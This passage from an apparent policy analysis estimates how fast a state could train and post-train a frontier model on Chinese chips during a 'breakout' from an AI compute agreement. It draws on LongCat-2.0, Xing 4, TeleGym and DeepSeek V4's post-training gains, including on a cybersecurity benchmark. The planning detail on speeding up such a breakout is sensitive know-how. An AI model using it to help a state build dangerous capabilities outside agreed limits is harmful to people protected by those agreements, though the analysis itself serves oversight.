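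These results make it unlikely that the R2 attempt failed simply because Ascend chips can't handle large runs. Huawei knew its own software and could choose model designs that suited the chip, whereas DeepSeek was making its first attempt, with code written for Nvidia chips. DeepSeek also trains its models in FP8, an 8-bit number format that, as Cunningham notes, the 910C does not support directly. Moving to that chip would therefore have meant changing the number format as well as the kernels.

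### LongCat-2.0

In June 2026 Meituan, the delivery company behind LongCat-Flash, announced a much larger model trained on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. The model card, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, gives 1.6 trillion total parameters, about 48 billion of them active, and more than 35 trillion training tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × (4.8 × 10¹⁰ parameters) × (3.5 × 10¹³ tokens) = 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

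That is slightly less than Huawei used for Pangu Ultra more than a year earlier. LongCat-2.0 was a harder run because about six times as many chips had to work together and the model used a mixture-of-experts design. But the largest documented runs on Chinese chips had not grown in total compute. The example run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about thirty times larger than these runs.

Meituan reports that the run had no rollbacks and no loss spikes from which the model failed to recover. A rollback here presumably means discarding recent training and returning to an earlier saved copy because the model has gone wrong. Some of the 50,000 accelerators must still have failed, but Meituan has not disclosed how often, or how much time it lost to saving and restarting.

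### How long the LongCat run took

Meituan has not published the duration either. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 1.7 million accelerator-days (one accelerator working for one day). Dividing by 50,000 accelerators gives

1.7 × 10⁶ ÷ 50,000 = 34 days

Cunningham gives the result as about 33 days, and the difference is only rounding. The parameter and token counts and the number of accelerators come from Meituan, but he had to assume the rest. He takes an MFU of 30 percent from Huawei's run on 6,000 chips, although communication is harder on a cluster eight times as large. He also assumes that training progressed for 40 to 75 percent of the elapsed time, and that each chip was about as fast as Huawei's 910B.

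The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions. Its figures are for 50,000 chips, each with a peak of 3.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

| MFU | Progress 40% of the time | Progress 60% of the time | Progress 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78 days | 52 days | 41 days |
| 30% | 52 days | 34 days | 28 days |

Meituan describes the run as taking "millions of accelerator-days". Cunningham considers this consistent with his figure of 1.7 million, but "millions" literally means at least two million, or 40 days. The formula also omits the extra computation that long texts require, and Meituan trained the model on hundreds of billions of tokens in texts up to a million tokens long. A run of six to ten weeks therefore seems more likely than one of 33 days.

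### Which chip Meituan used

Meituan refers to the hardware only as "AI ASIC superpods" (an ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of task), and outside accounts disagree about which chip it was. Cunningham argues that it was a 910B-class chip because of its limited memory. Meituan said that its accelerators had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes, and that memory was the main bottleneck. A 910B has 64 gigabytes. The 910C, with 128, and the newer 950 series, with 112 to 144, seem to have too much. The version of the 950 best suited to training was also not due until late 2026, after the run had finished.

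The argument is good against the 950 but weaker against the 910C. A 910C has two processors in one package, each with 64 gigabytes of memory, and software can treat them as separate devices. That is probably why *SLAI T-Rex* gives 64 gigabytes per chip. If Meituan counted the same way, each of its accelerators could be half of a 910C.

The cluster's layout fits this reading. Meituan linked up to 48 machines into each superpod. At eight chips per machine, that is up to 384 chips, the number of 910Cs in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system. Meituan could also have used another Chinese company's chip with less than 80 gigabytes of memory.

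The run-time estimate is about the same whether Meituan used 910Bs or half-910Cs, since the two processors have similar speed. The distinction matters more for estimating how many chips other Chinese developers could use in the same way, because 50,000 halves would be only 25,000 complete 910Cs.

### From LongCat to a stronger model

LongCat-2.0 is a capable model but was not at the frontier when it was released. Meituan reports a score of 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software, compared with 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham puts LongCat-2.0's overall results near those of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

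Cunningham also estimates what it would take to train a stronger model, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Moonshot has not published the number of training tokens, so Cunningham assumes 35 trillion, the same as LongCat, and estimates 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (The usual formula gives 2.2 × 10²⁵.) He estimates that the run would take 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DT chips, or between 33 and 146 days depending on utilization and failures. The same number of Nvidia's GB300 chips could do it in about five days.

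Applied to the example run, these figures give a much slower breakout than the previous section's calculation for the 910C. The example run needs 12.5 times as much compute as Cunningham's K3 estimate. On 100,000 950DT chips it would take

49 days × 12.5 ÷ 2 = 306 days

with a range of 206 to 913 days. The earlier figure for 100,000 910C chips was 148 days at an MFU of 34 percent, but that assumed the cluster would run 90 percent of the time. With progress only 60 percent of the time, 148 days would become 222. Reliability on a large Chinese cluster could therefore matter as much as the speed of the kernels, and Meituan has published neither figure.

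### Xing 4 and a model shaped for the chip

China Telecom's *TeleChat to Xing4* (November 2026) describes a series of models developed for Ascend. The company pretrained the largest one covered in detail, which has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips. The report focuses on engineering methods and has no chapter on the training data or the history of the run. If China Telecom used 35 trillion tokens, the run took about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third as much as LongCat-2.0. At an MFU of 30 percent, and with the run making progress 60 percent of the time, that would take about 37 days.

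The model's shape shows what developers can gain by designing for a particular chip. The 910C's matrix unit is strong relative to its vector unit and memory. Each layer of a model needs work that does not use the matrix unit, such as normalizing numbers, choosing experts and moving data. A model with many narrow layers repeats this work more often and gives the matrix unit smaller multiplications.

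China Telecom compared two designs:

| | Deeper design | Wider design (chosen) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 60 | 45 |
| Width of each expert | 1,536 | 2,048 |
| Experts available per layer | 256 | 256 |
| Experts used per token | 6 | 8 |

The total size of the experts stays almost the same, since 60 × 1,536 and 45 × 2,048 both equal 92,160. The wider design has fewer attention layers but uses more and larger experts for each token, so the number of active parameters is also similar. Training throughput was about 10 percent higher in large-scale measurements.

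A 10 percent gain in throughput cuts the time per step by 9 percent. If all of that saving came from having a quarter fewer layers, the fixed work in each layer would have taken up about 36 percent of the time per step in the deeper design. The real share could differ, because larger multiplications also run more efficiently.

Huawei had done a similar search for Pangu Ultra MoE, simulating about 10,000 combinations of depth, width and number of experts. It chose a design with 61 layers, which was nearly 15 percent faster in training than an otherwise identical one with 66. The simulator predicted that a forward and backward pass would take 15.5 seconds, and it took 17.2 in the real run on about 6,000 chips. This is accurate enough for ranking designs, so a state could choose a suitable shape without occupying a large cluster.

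Training a model designed for Nvidia chips on Huawei's chips would not necessarily waste much computing time. The model shape Huawei chose for its own chips is close to that of DeepSeek-V3, which also has 61 layers but is slightly narrower. A state in a hurry could accept a 10 percent slowdown, which would add about two weeks to a 148-day run, if redesigning the model and testing the new recipe would take longer.

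### Problems that grow with the cluster

China Telecom also changed how it divided the model among chips. With four pipeline stages and eight small batches, a standard schedule leaves chips idle for

(4 − 1) ÷ (8 + 4 − 1) = 27 percent of the time

The company removed the pipeline. It spread each layer's parameters across chips in the same superpod, where connections are fast, and collected them just before computing that layer. In tests on 1,024 chips with very long texts, the time per step fell from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds.

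Muon, a newer optimizer than Adam, needs a whole matrix of parameters at once, and the first version of the software made every chip that held part of a matrix repeat the same calculation. Assigning each matrix to one chip cut the step time further, to 28.9 seconds.

Some gains were larger on a large cluster. Reserving processor cores for training, as the TeleChat3 team had done, raised throughput by 1 to 2 percent on 512 chips and by 5 to 10 percent on 8,192, where more servers have to wait for each delayed one. Engineers testing on a small cluster could easily dismiss these delays as unimportant.

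### ByteDance's disclosure

According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026), TikTok's owner, ByteDance, revealed in December 2026 that it had used Chinese chips to pretrain its Seed-OSS models, which it had released in August 2025. The company did not say which chip it used, how many, or how long the run took. The main model has 36 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, which implies about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute.

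ByteDance had therefore finished a substantial run on Chinese chips by the time the press reported DeepSeek's failure, but outsiders did not learn of it for more than a year. A foreign government that relied on public announcements would have underestimated how many Chinese companies had done such a run.

ByteDance's managers say that their team lags well behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the Seed-OSS run will help to prepare larger ones on the next generation of Chinese chips. They also estimate that leading foreign developers may pretrain on nearly 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them synthetic, compared with the 32 to 35 trillion in published reports. To get 100 trillion usable synthetic tokens, a developer might have to generate 1,000 trillion.

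If this estimate is right, preparing a frontier corpus takes much more compute than the public examples suggest. Generating 1,000 trillion tokens with a model of 10 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice as much as the LongCat run. 100,000 chips like the H100 would need about 58 days to do this at 4 percent of peak speed, the figure from the corpus section. A state could do this work before a breakout if it was still allowed to use language models. However, the estimate is a competitor's guess, and a state that only wanted to match a published model could use less compute.

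### DeepSeek's route to V5

DeepSeek moved its finished models to Huawei's Ascend chips long before its training. Huawei's leadership decided on 28 January 2025 to support the models on its cloud, and the first large deployment followed around the Chinese New Year holiday, according to a Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026). Deployment therefore took days or weeks.

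DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and said that it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that part of the training ran on Ascend chips, but neither DeepSeek nor Huawei specified which part. In a leaked conversation with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put the company's allocation at roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham calculates that this would be enough to serve DeepSeek's users and do much of its post-training, but finds no proof that V4's pretraining ran on Huawei chips. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026), published in the South China Morning Post in June 2026, reported that none of China's top models was known to have been pretrained on Chinese chips.

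The software has improved since then. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek published Ascend versions of several of its main libraries, including those for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's software and chips by 2028 or even 2027. In November DeepSeek added a sparse-attention kernel for the Ascend 950 that reached 98.5 percent of the chip's peak speed. That speed was for reading a user's input, which needs only a forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, so it may not be as fast.

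DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's Ascend chips for its next model, V5, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), which cites a Chinese newspaper's industry sources. The newspaper specifies that the chips would be used for pretraining. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, identifies the chip as the Ascend 950, which supports the FP8 arithmetic that DeepSeek prefers. If V5 succeeds, it would be the clearest sign yet that a leading Chinese developer no longer needs Nvidia for its most important training runs.

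A successful run would then come about two years after DeepSeek's failed attempt. That gap is a poor estimate of how long a breakout project would need, because DeepSeek still had Nvidia chips and could wait for better Huawei hardware. It does show that even a very good team may not solve the problem in its first few months.

### How much time switching adds

The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that switching from Nvidia to Huawei would disrupt development for about three months. An August 2026 article in the South China Morning Post put the extra time and cost of switching at 50 percent or more, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Nvidia chips*, a summary from a Mexican university.

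The two estimates agree for a six-month project, where 50 percent is three months. The newer estimate gives at least six months for a one-year project, but only one month for a two-month project. The estimates also seem to measure different things. Three months of disruption sounds like a single delay while engineers learn the new system. A percentage could include slower chips and extra maintenance, which continue after the switch, so anyone who adds 50 percent to a run-time calculation that already uses the Ascend chips' lower speed may count the effect of the slower chips twice.

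Circumstances have changed most since the older estimate. When the Financial Times published it, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were only starting to test alternatives to Nvidia, according to a Reuters summary of the article (Kaur, *Chinese tech companies prepare for AI future without Nvidia, FT reports*). Huawei had not yet opened up CANN, and DeepSeek's Ascend libraries were more than a year away. A team that starts now can reuse this software, and AI agents can write and tune many of the remaining kernels. A competent team that copies a design already running on Ascend may therefore need less than three months.

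The newer estimate is harder to dismiss because it appeared two months after Meituan announced LongCat-2.0, so that run can't have made it out of date. The successful runs also show only that switching is possible, since neither Meituan nor ByteDance has said how many months it spent preparing for its run or how many engineers worked on it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on a visit to a Chinese AI conference, still lists the engineering time spent adapting models to Chinese chips as one of the main burdens on developers there.

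### First-time and repeat costs

China Telecom's history helps distinguish the effort of switching to Chinese chips from the effort of later runs. The company trained an early TeleChat model on 640 Nvidia A100 chips. For the next generation it moved to a cluster of up to 8,000 Ascend chips, according to *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025). TeleChat3 came next, including a trillion-parameter version trained on 8,192 Ascend chips. Xing 4 followed, and China Telecom is now training a version with around a trillion parameters.

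The company started Xing 4 with trained engineers, a working relationship with Huawei, a method for finding numerical errors and knowledge of which model shapes suited the hardware, so it did not have to develop these again. Liu and colleagues had already chosen relatively few, wide layers for TeleChat3, with 45 in the smallest version and 61 in the largest.

Some work had to be repeated. Xing 4 used a new way of splitting the model, a new optimizer and sparse attention, and each needed its own software. China Telecom also had to set up and test its reserved processor cores again for the new cluster. Much of this work came from changing the model or the machines. A state that kept the same model design and chips would avoid most of it, but would still have to check the numbers and tune the full cluster.

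Meituan also had experience before it trained LongCat-2.0. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* describes training LongCat-Flash, an earlier model, on tens of thousands of accelerators but does not identify them as Chinese or foreign. Even if they were Nvidia chips, the company had learned to run a large cluster and train a mixture-of-experts model before it attempted the larger run.

A reasonable guess is that a strong team new to Ascend would need three to six months before it could trust a large pretraining run. An experienced team might need two to four weeks for a familiar design on familiar chips, and one to three months for a new design or chip generation. These ranges exclude the training itself, which is slower. At least four Chinese organizations (Huawei, China Telecom, Meituan and ByteDance) have completed large pretraining runs on domestic chips, so a Chinese breakout project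 could probably start with an experienced team.

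## Preparing post-training before the base model exists

Post-training comes last in a breakout project, so a delay there delays the whole project. However, much of the work doesn't involve the new base model, and a state could finish that part long before the model exists.

The table sorts the work by stage. A sandbox is a computer environment where a model can run programs without affecting anything outside it. A rollout is one attempt by the model at a task.

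| Stage | A state can prepare | Has to wait for the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the context length | Long documents and questions about them | The extra training |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Problems and example answers | The training, and the choice of how often to repeat the examples |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, graders, sandboxes and rollout software | Measuring how hard each task is for the model, and the learning itself |
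| Evaluation | Tests and the software that runs them | The final tests |

### Extending the context length

A model's context length is the amount of text it can process at once. Long texts take more computation per token, so developers pretrain mostly on short ones and add long ones at the end. NVIDIA pretrained *Nemotron 3 Super* on 25 trillion tokens, then lengthened its context by training it on 34 billion more, in sequences of about a million tokens. Its mathematics scores fell slightly, so NVIDIA trained it on another 17 billion tokens, alternating between million-token and 4,000-token sequences. The two phases together used 0.2 percent as many tokens as pretraining.

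Long-context training data carries over easily from one model to the next. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that NVIDIA reused the whole long-context mixture of Nemotron 3 Ultra for the smaller Nemotron 3.5 Super, which has 12 billion active parameters. A fifth of that mixture consisted of questions about long documents that NVIDIA had prepared for earlier models, and the rest came from its pretraining data. A state could store such a mixture alongside its pretraining corpus.

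### Fine-tuning on example answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from prompts paired with good responses. It predicts each token of the response, as it predicted text during pretraining. Existing language models can write the responses, so a state can collect them before it has a base model of its own.

For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA wanted examples of a model working in command-line coding tools. It generated about 20,000 requests covering 24 typical actions and removed about 5,000 that assumed existing code. It added about 3,000 problems from real software projects and 10,000 web development tasks. Then it recorded how open models such as Qwen3-Coder handled all of these in several coding tools and filtered the recordings for use as examples.

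This method produces a lot of data from a small amount of expert work. NVIDIA turned 565 finance questions written by experts into 366,243 question-and-answer pairs by varying the company, year and wording. One model wrote five answers to each question, and a larger model chose the best.

Reasoning problems stay useful longer than their answers. NVIDIA reused the problems from Nemotron 3 Ultra to train Nemotron 3.5 Super, but had newer models solve them again. Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote the mathematics and science solutions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the proofs, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 solved the programming problems. A state that expected to lose access to foreign models could generate and store the answers beforehand.

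Some post-training choices depend on how the new model responds to the data. When NVIDIA trained Ultra mainly on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers, its reasoning scores hardly improved after the first pass through the examples. Nemotron 3.5 Super, trained on Kimi K3's answers, kept improving over several passes. NVIDIA suspects this is because K3's reasoning is more concise and a smaller model therefore has to see it more often.

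NVIDIA also found that a single stage of fine-tuning made Nemotron 3 Super noticeably worse at giving short answers to long inputs. The training loss was an average over all response tokens, so long responses counted for much more than short ones. If one response has 10,000 tokens and another has 100, the longer one gets 99 percent of the weight. NVIDIA added a second stage that averaged the loss within each conversation and then across conversations, which gives the two responses equal weight.

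### Reinforcement learning with TeleGym

Reinforcement learning needs more software than the other stages because the model has to act in many environments while its parameters change. China Telecom built TeleGym to run these environments for Xing 4. *TeleChat to Xing4* describes how TeleGym works with the programs that record attempts and update the model.

The work starts with task synthesis. AI agents propose and refine tasks, each with an instruction, a starting environment and grading criteria. For example, a coding task might include a request to fix a bug, an existing project that contains it, and tests that check that the bug is gone and the rest of the project still works.

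Other agents then attempt each candidate task from the same starting point. China Telecom runs these agents in several harnesses, which are programs that give a model its tools and pass back the results. The attempts reveal missing software, or tests that check for requirements missing from the instruction. The developers remove unusable and repetitive tasks. They can do all of this with existing models.

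During training, TeleGym sets up a sandbox for each attempt, with the necessary files and tools, and starts a harness. The harness requests the model's next action through a server, which records every token the model generates, the probability the model gave it, and which version of the model was running. When the agent finishes, tests or another language model grade the result. Mathematics problems don't use a sandbox and only need their answers checked.

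The server then groups attempts at the same task. In the simplest version of this method, the learning signal for an attempt is

signal = reward of this attempt − average reward of the group

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and each success gets a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25. Each successful attempt gets a signal of 0.75, which makes its actions more likely in future, and each failed one gets −0.25. An attempt with hundreds of model calls still counts only once in the average. TeleGym distinguishes a failed attempt from a grader failure, because otherwise a server fault would train the model to avoid good actions.

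Generation and learning run on separate sets of chips. The learning chips can start an update as soon as they have enough graded groups of attempts, while the other chips keep generating more. Some attempts take much longer than others, so the scheduler starts more than the next update needs and saves the surplus for later. It also limits how many attempts can be unfinished or waiting, so that fast generation doesn't build up a backlog of outdated attempts.

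After an update, the generating chips need the new parameters. The system stops accepting requests, interrupts generation, installs the parameters and resumes. Unfinished attempts continue with the new version. An agent that has spent an hour on a bug, for example, keeps its files and the history of its work.

An attempt can therefore contain actions from several versions of the model. The training program corrects for this by weighting each token by

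probability under the new version ÷ probability under the version that generated it

If the old version gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the new one gives it 0.3, the weight is 1.5. This makes up for the old version choosing the token less often than the new one would. The server records the original probability so that the weight can be calculated. The developers can also discard attempts that are too old. They then remove the whole group, since removing only some attempts would change the average.

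A state could build and test all of this with any language model that already ran on its chips. It could also practise the learning on Ascend, where *SLAI T-Rex* showed that a team could make post-training much faster.

### Measuring how hard the tasks are

Whether a task teaches the model anything depends on how good the model is. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, each reward equals the average and the signal is zero. When the model solves a task with probability p, the chance of this is

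p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

| Chance of solving the task | Chance that 16 attempts teach nothing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 44% |

NVIDIA measured the difficulty of its agent tasks for Nemotron 3.5 Super by testing the model on them after 120 reinforcement learning updates. For a finance environment, it used each question's measured difficulty to assign it to fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A state could rank its tasks from easy to hard with an existing model, but it would have to test the new model to learn how hard the first tasks should be.

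The measurement has to wait, but it doesn't take long. Suppose the state tests 25,600 tasks, the number in one of NVIDIA's reasoning sets, with 16 attempts per task and 50,000 tokens per attempt. That makes about 2 × 10¹⁰ tokens. A cluster of 100,000 chips running at 4 percent of peak speed would take about four hours to generate them with the example run's model, which has 1.4 trillion active parameters.

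### What post-training costs in computing and time

Nemotron 3.5 Super started from Nemotron 3 Super, so the stages that NVIDIA added later can be compared with the original pretraining. The figure for reinforcement learning is an upper limit, because it assumes that every attempt reached the maximum length of 131,072 tokens:

120 updates × 8,192 attempts × 131,072 tokens = 1.3 × 10¹¹ tokens

| Stage | Tokens | Compared with 25 trillion in pretraining |
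|---|---|---|
| Learning from a larger model's predictions | 1 trillion | 4% |
| Adding Indian languages | 100 billion | 0.4% |
| Extending the context length | 35 billion | 0.14% |
| Training on software-engineering data | 65.4 billion | 0.26% |
| Restoring the context length | 9 billion | 0.04% |
| Main reinforcement learning phase | at most 129 billion | at most 0.5% |

Reinforcement learning takes about 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token, 2 to generate it and 6 to learn from it. The main phase therefore used at most about 0.7 percent as much compute as pretraining, not counting the extra computation for long texts. The table also leaves out fine-tuning (one experimental run used 33 billion tokens) and the specialized models described below. Frontier developers may do many times more reinforcement learning than NVIDIA did here.

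The share of chip time is higher because modern reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating answers, which uses chips inefficiently, as Cunningham notes. For the 1.4-trillion-parameter model, 100,000 chips would take about 25 hours to generate NVIDIA's upper limit of tokens at 4 percent of peak speed, and another nine hours to train the model on them. The chips generating answers can run independent copies of the model, so they don't need the fast connections that pretraining requires, and a state could use scattered clusters for this work.

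More chips can't shorten the longest attempts. At 50 tokens per second, a response of 131,072 tokens takes 44 minutes. NVIDIA allowed up to two hours for each attempt at its agent tasks. If every update waited for a two-hour attempt, 120 updates would take ten days on any number of chips. Carrying unfinished attempts across updates, as China Telecom does, avoids much of the waiting. But developers limit how many updates old an attempt may be, and NVIDIA's limit for agent tasks was one.

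NVIDIA trained several copies of Nemotron 3.5 Super separately, each on a different kind of task, such as reasoning, agent work or conversation, and then combined their abilities in one model. The copies can be trained at the same time, so a state with plenty of chips could use this method to finish post-training sooner.

NVIDIA used only 21 environments for Nemotron 3 Super, though each can hold thousands of tasks. A programming environment for Nemotron 3.5 Super has 2,847 training problems from past competitions, each with a program that tests the solution. For software engineering, NVIDIA used three public collections (SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench) that supply real bug reports and ready-made sandboxes. NVIDIA has also published many of its own environments and fine-tuning examples, so a newcomer wouldn't have to build everything itself.

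DeepSeek's release dates give an idea of how much calendar time post-training takes. According to DeepSeek (2026), it released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 and the official V4-Pro on 13 August. It released the official version of the smaller V4-Flash, with new post-training, on 31 July, 98 days after the preview. That interval probably overstates the time needed for post-training, since DeepSeek was improving both models at once and had to prepare them for customers. DeepSeek later updated another model, V4.1-Flash, after 37 days.

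A reasonable guess is that a state with tested tasks and working software would need four to eight weeks for post-training. A state that started building them only when pretraining ended might need three to six months, mostly to write tasks and find mistakes in the graders.

### What a rehearsal achieves and misses

A state can rehearse post-training on an older or smaller model. This should reveal sandboxes that crash, graders that reject correct answers and rollout software that loses unfinished work. Some of the training can also carry over to the new base model.

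For example, Nemotron 3.5 Super has an add-on that speeds up generation by guessing several tokens ahead, which the main model then checks together. NVIDIA first trained the add-on on a version of the model that had completed only fine-tuning. When it moved the add-on to the finished model, the average number of tokens accepted per check rose from 3.79 to 4.44. Another 25,000 training steps on the finished model raised this only to 4.61, so nearly 80 percent of the total gain came from work on the earlier version.

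A rehearsal can still miss side effects that depend on the model or the order of the stages. After NVIDIA extended the context length of Nemotron 3.5 Super with its reused data, the model scored 79.9 on RULER-1M, which tests how well a model uses a text of about a million tokens. NVIDIA then trained it on software-engineering data, such as whole code repositories and bug reports with their fixes, in sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. The score fell to 33.5, even though 5 percent of this data came from the long-context mixture. Training on another 9 billion tokens with the original long-context recipe raised the score to 81.0.

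NVIDIA's smaller model from the same generation, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, skipped the software-engineering stage, so training it could not have revealed the problem in advance. A useful rehearsal would have needed every stage in the right order, with a test on long texts after each.

The repair is quick if the data is ready. Training the 1.4-trillion-parameter model on 9 billion tokens takes 8 × 10²² FLOP by the usual formula, or about 36 minutes on 100,000 chips at a model FLOPs utilization of 35 percent. Million-token sequences need much more computation than the formula includes, but the training would still probably take only hours. Most of the delay would come from noticing the problem and finding its cause.

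NVIDIA also had to adjust the last stage to the model. When it combined the abilities of its specialized copies, some test scores peaked within a few updates and then declined, while others improved slowly. NVIDIA therefore split the stage in two and trained the faster-improving abilities first. A state could write the software for this in advance, but it would have to work out the timing on its own model.

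### Preparing the final tests

A government could write secret test questions and reliable graders years before a breakout. It should also prepare several harnesses, because a model can look much weaker in an unfamiliar one.

Nemotron 3.5 Super was tested before and after its software-engineering stage on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. NVIDIA gave both versions the same short fine-tuning so that they could be compared. With OpenAI's Codex harness, the share of problems solved rose from 48.4 to 61.8 percent, but with the OpenHands harness it rose only from 71.3 to 71.9 percent. A developer who had tested only with OpenHands would have concluded that the stage had almost no effect.

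The finished model's performance also depends on how the government runs it. Running several agents in parallel and having the model check their work raised one model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, from 62.7 to 71.9 percent without further training. A government that relied on a single simple test could therefore wrongly conclude that its breakout had failed.

Running the tests needn't take long. DeepSeek recommends allowing up to 384,000 output tokens when its updated V4-Flash reasons at length, and generating that many takes about two hours at 50 tokens per second. Thousands of tests can run at the same time, though experiments outside a computer could take much longer.

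### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another. The simplest kind is fine-tuning on the other model's answers, which requires only customer access to that model. If the developer has the other model's parameters, it can also train on the probabilities that model assigns to possible next tokens, which contain more information than the single token in an answer.

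Before post-training Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA trained it on 1 trillion tokens using such probabilities from Nemotron 3 Ultra, a teacher model with about 55 billion active parameters. By the usual formulas, running the teacher and training the student took about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP in total, a tenth of the compute for the student's original pretraining.

Distillation and the later training before fine-tuning improved broad knowledge only a little. The base model's score rose from 75.65 to 76.25 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of university-level knowledge, and from 60 to 66 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

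NVIDIA used another kind of distillation to combine the specialized copies after reinforcement learning. The student writes a response, and the copy that specializes in the subject rates each token:

signal = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the signal is +0.69, so training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05 instead, the signal is −1.39, and training makes the token less likely. Every token gets a signal, while ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward to a whole attempt. This stage needed about 56,000 attempts over 70 updates, compared with about 983,000 attempts in the main reinforcement learning phase.

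After post-training, Nemotron 3.5 Super solved 51.78 percent of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, and did better than the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra. Good post-training can therefore make up for a large difference in size, at least where the work can be graded with tests.

### DeepSeek's V4-Flash update

The July 2026 update of V4-Flash is stronger evidence, because DeepSeek did not change the pretrained model. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek：DeepSeek-V4-Flash正式版API上线公测* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, quotes DeepSeek as saying that it kept the structure and size of the April preview and redid only the post-training. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and V4-Pro has 49 billion, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek又更新了，这次梁文锋没放大招* (2026).

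The table compares the two previews with the official versions. The scores come from DeepSeek's model cards, as reproduced in crusoeai's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* and FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*. Two results for the official V4-Pro come from NVIDIA's copy of the model card.

| Test | Flash preview | Flash official | Pro preview | Pro official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 61.8 | 82.7 | 72.1 | 87.9 |
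| NL2Repo (writing whole software projects) | 39.4 | 54.2 | 38.5 | 61.5 |
| Cybergym (cybersecurity) | 38.7 | 76.7 | 52.7 | 83.3 |
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 7.3 | 54.4 | 12.8 | 62.7 |
| Toolathlon-Verified (using software tools) | 49.7 | 70.3 | 55.9 | 74.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert knowledge) | 34.8 | 37.8 | 37.7 | 42.7 |

The updated V4-Flash overtook the V4-Pro preview on every test in the table, though by only 0.1 points on the last. It also overtook the preview on four other agent tests, two of which are DeepSeek's own. But it scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on all nine agent tests.

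DeepSeek tested the official V4-Flash on coding tasks with its own harness and at the highest reasoning effort. If it tested the previews under less favorable conditions, some of the gain came from the setup. Nemotron 3.5 Super's results show that changing the harness can make a large difference. But *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the official V4-Flash also outperformed the V4-Pro preview in independent tests.

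Huxiu warns that long reasoning could cancel out the model's low price per token. This matters to companies, but a government that wants a dangerous capability would probably accept the higher cost.

### Could a state skip pretraining?

These results suggest a much faster route to a breakout. DeepSeek has published V4's weights (its parameters), so anyone can download them. At one byte per parameter, V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would take about 21 minutes to download at 10 gigabits per second. A state could start with such weights and skip corpus preparation and the 110-day example run, unless an agreement had made governments destroy them. The remaining work would need far less compute, and much of it could run on scattered chips.

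New post-training nearly doubled V4-Flash's score on Cybergym, from 38.7 to 76.7. A state that mainly wanted a model for cyberattacks might get most of what it needed this way, which worries people who want to limit dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek's two intervals suggest that the work could take roughly five to fourteen weeks.

The main objection is that the quality of the base model limits what post-training can add. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that sometimes succeed, so it needs some successes to begin with. The V4-Flash preview solved 7.3 percent of DeepSWE tasks. If it had the same chance of solving every task, 70 percent of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success. If a model solves a task only once in a million attempts, 99.998 percent of such groups would contain none.

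This limit can move, because a model that learns easier tasks may begin to succeed at harder ones. Developers can also add example solutions from a stronger model. But these methods stop working when nobody has a model that can do the hardest tasks, and they help little where no program or person can grade the result quickly.

The official V4-Pro, released two weeks after the V4-Flash update, gives the objection some support. V4-Pro, which has the larger base model, beat the updated V4-Flash on every test in the table, though its lead was modest on most agent tasks. The lead was larger than it had been between the previews on NL2Repo, DeepSWE and Humanity's Last Exam, and smaller on the other three tests.

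The type of task mattered more. V4-Flash gained 47 points on DeepSWE but only 3 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. The low starting scores also suggest that DeepSeek had done little training on long agent tasks before the preview, so the first thorough attempt brought unusually large gains. A state that repeated the post-training on the updated model would probably gain less.

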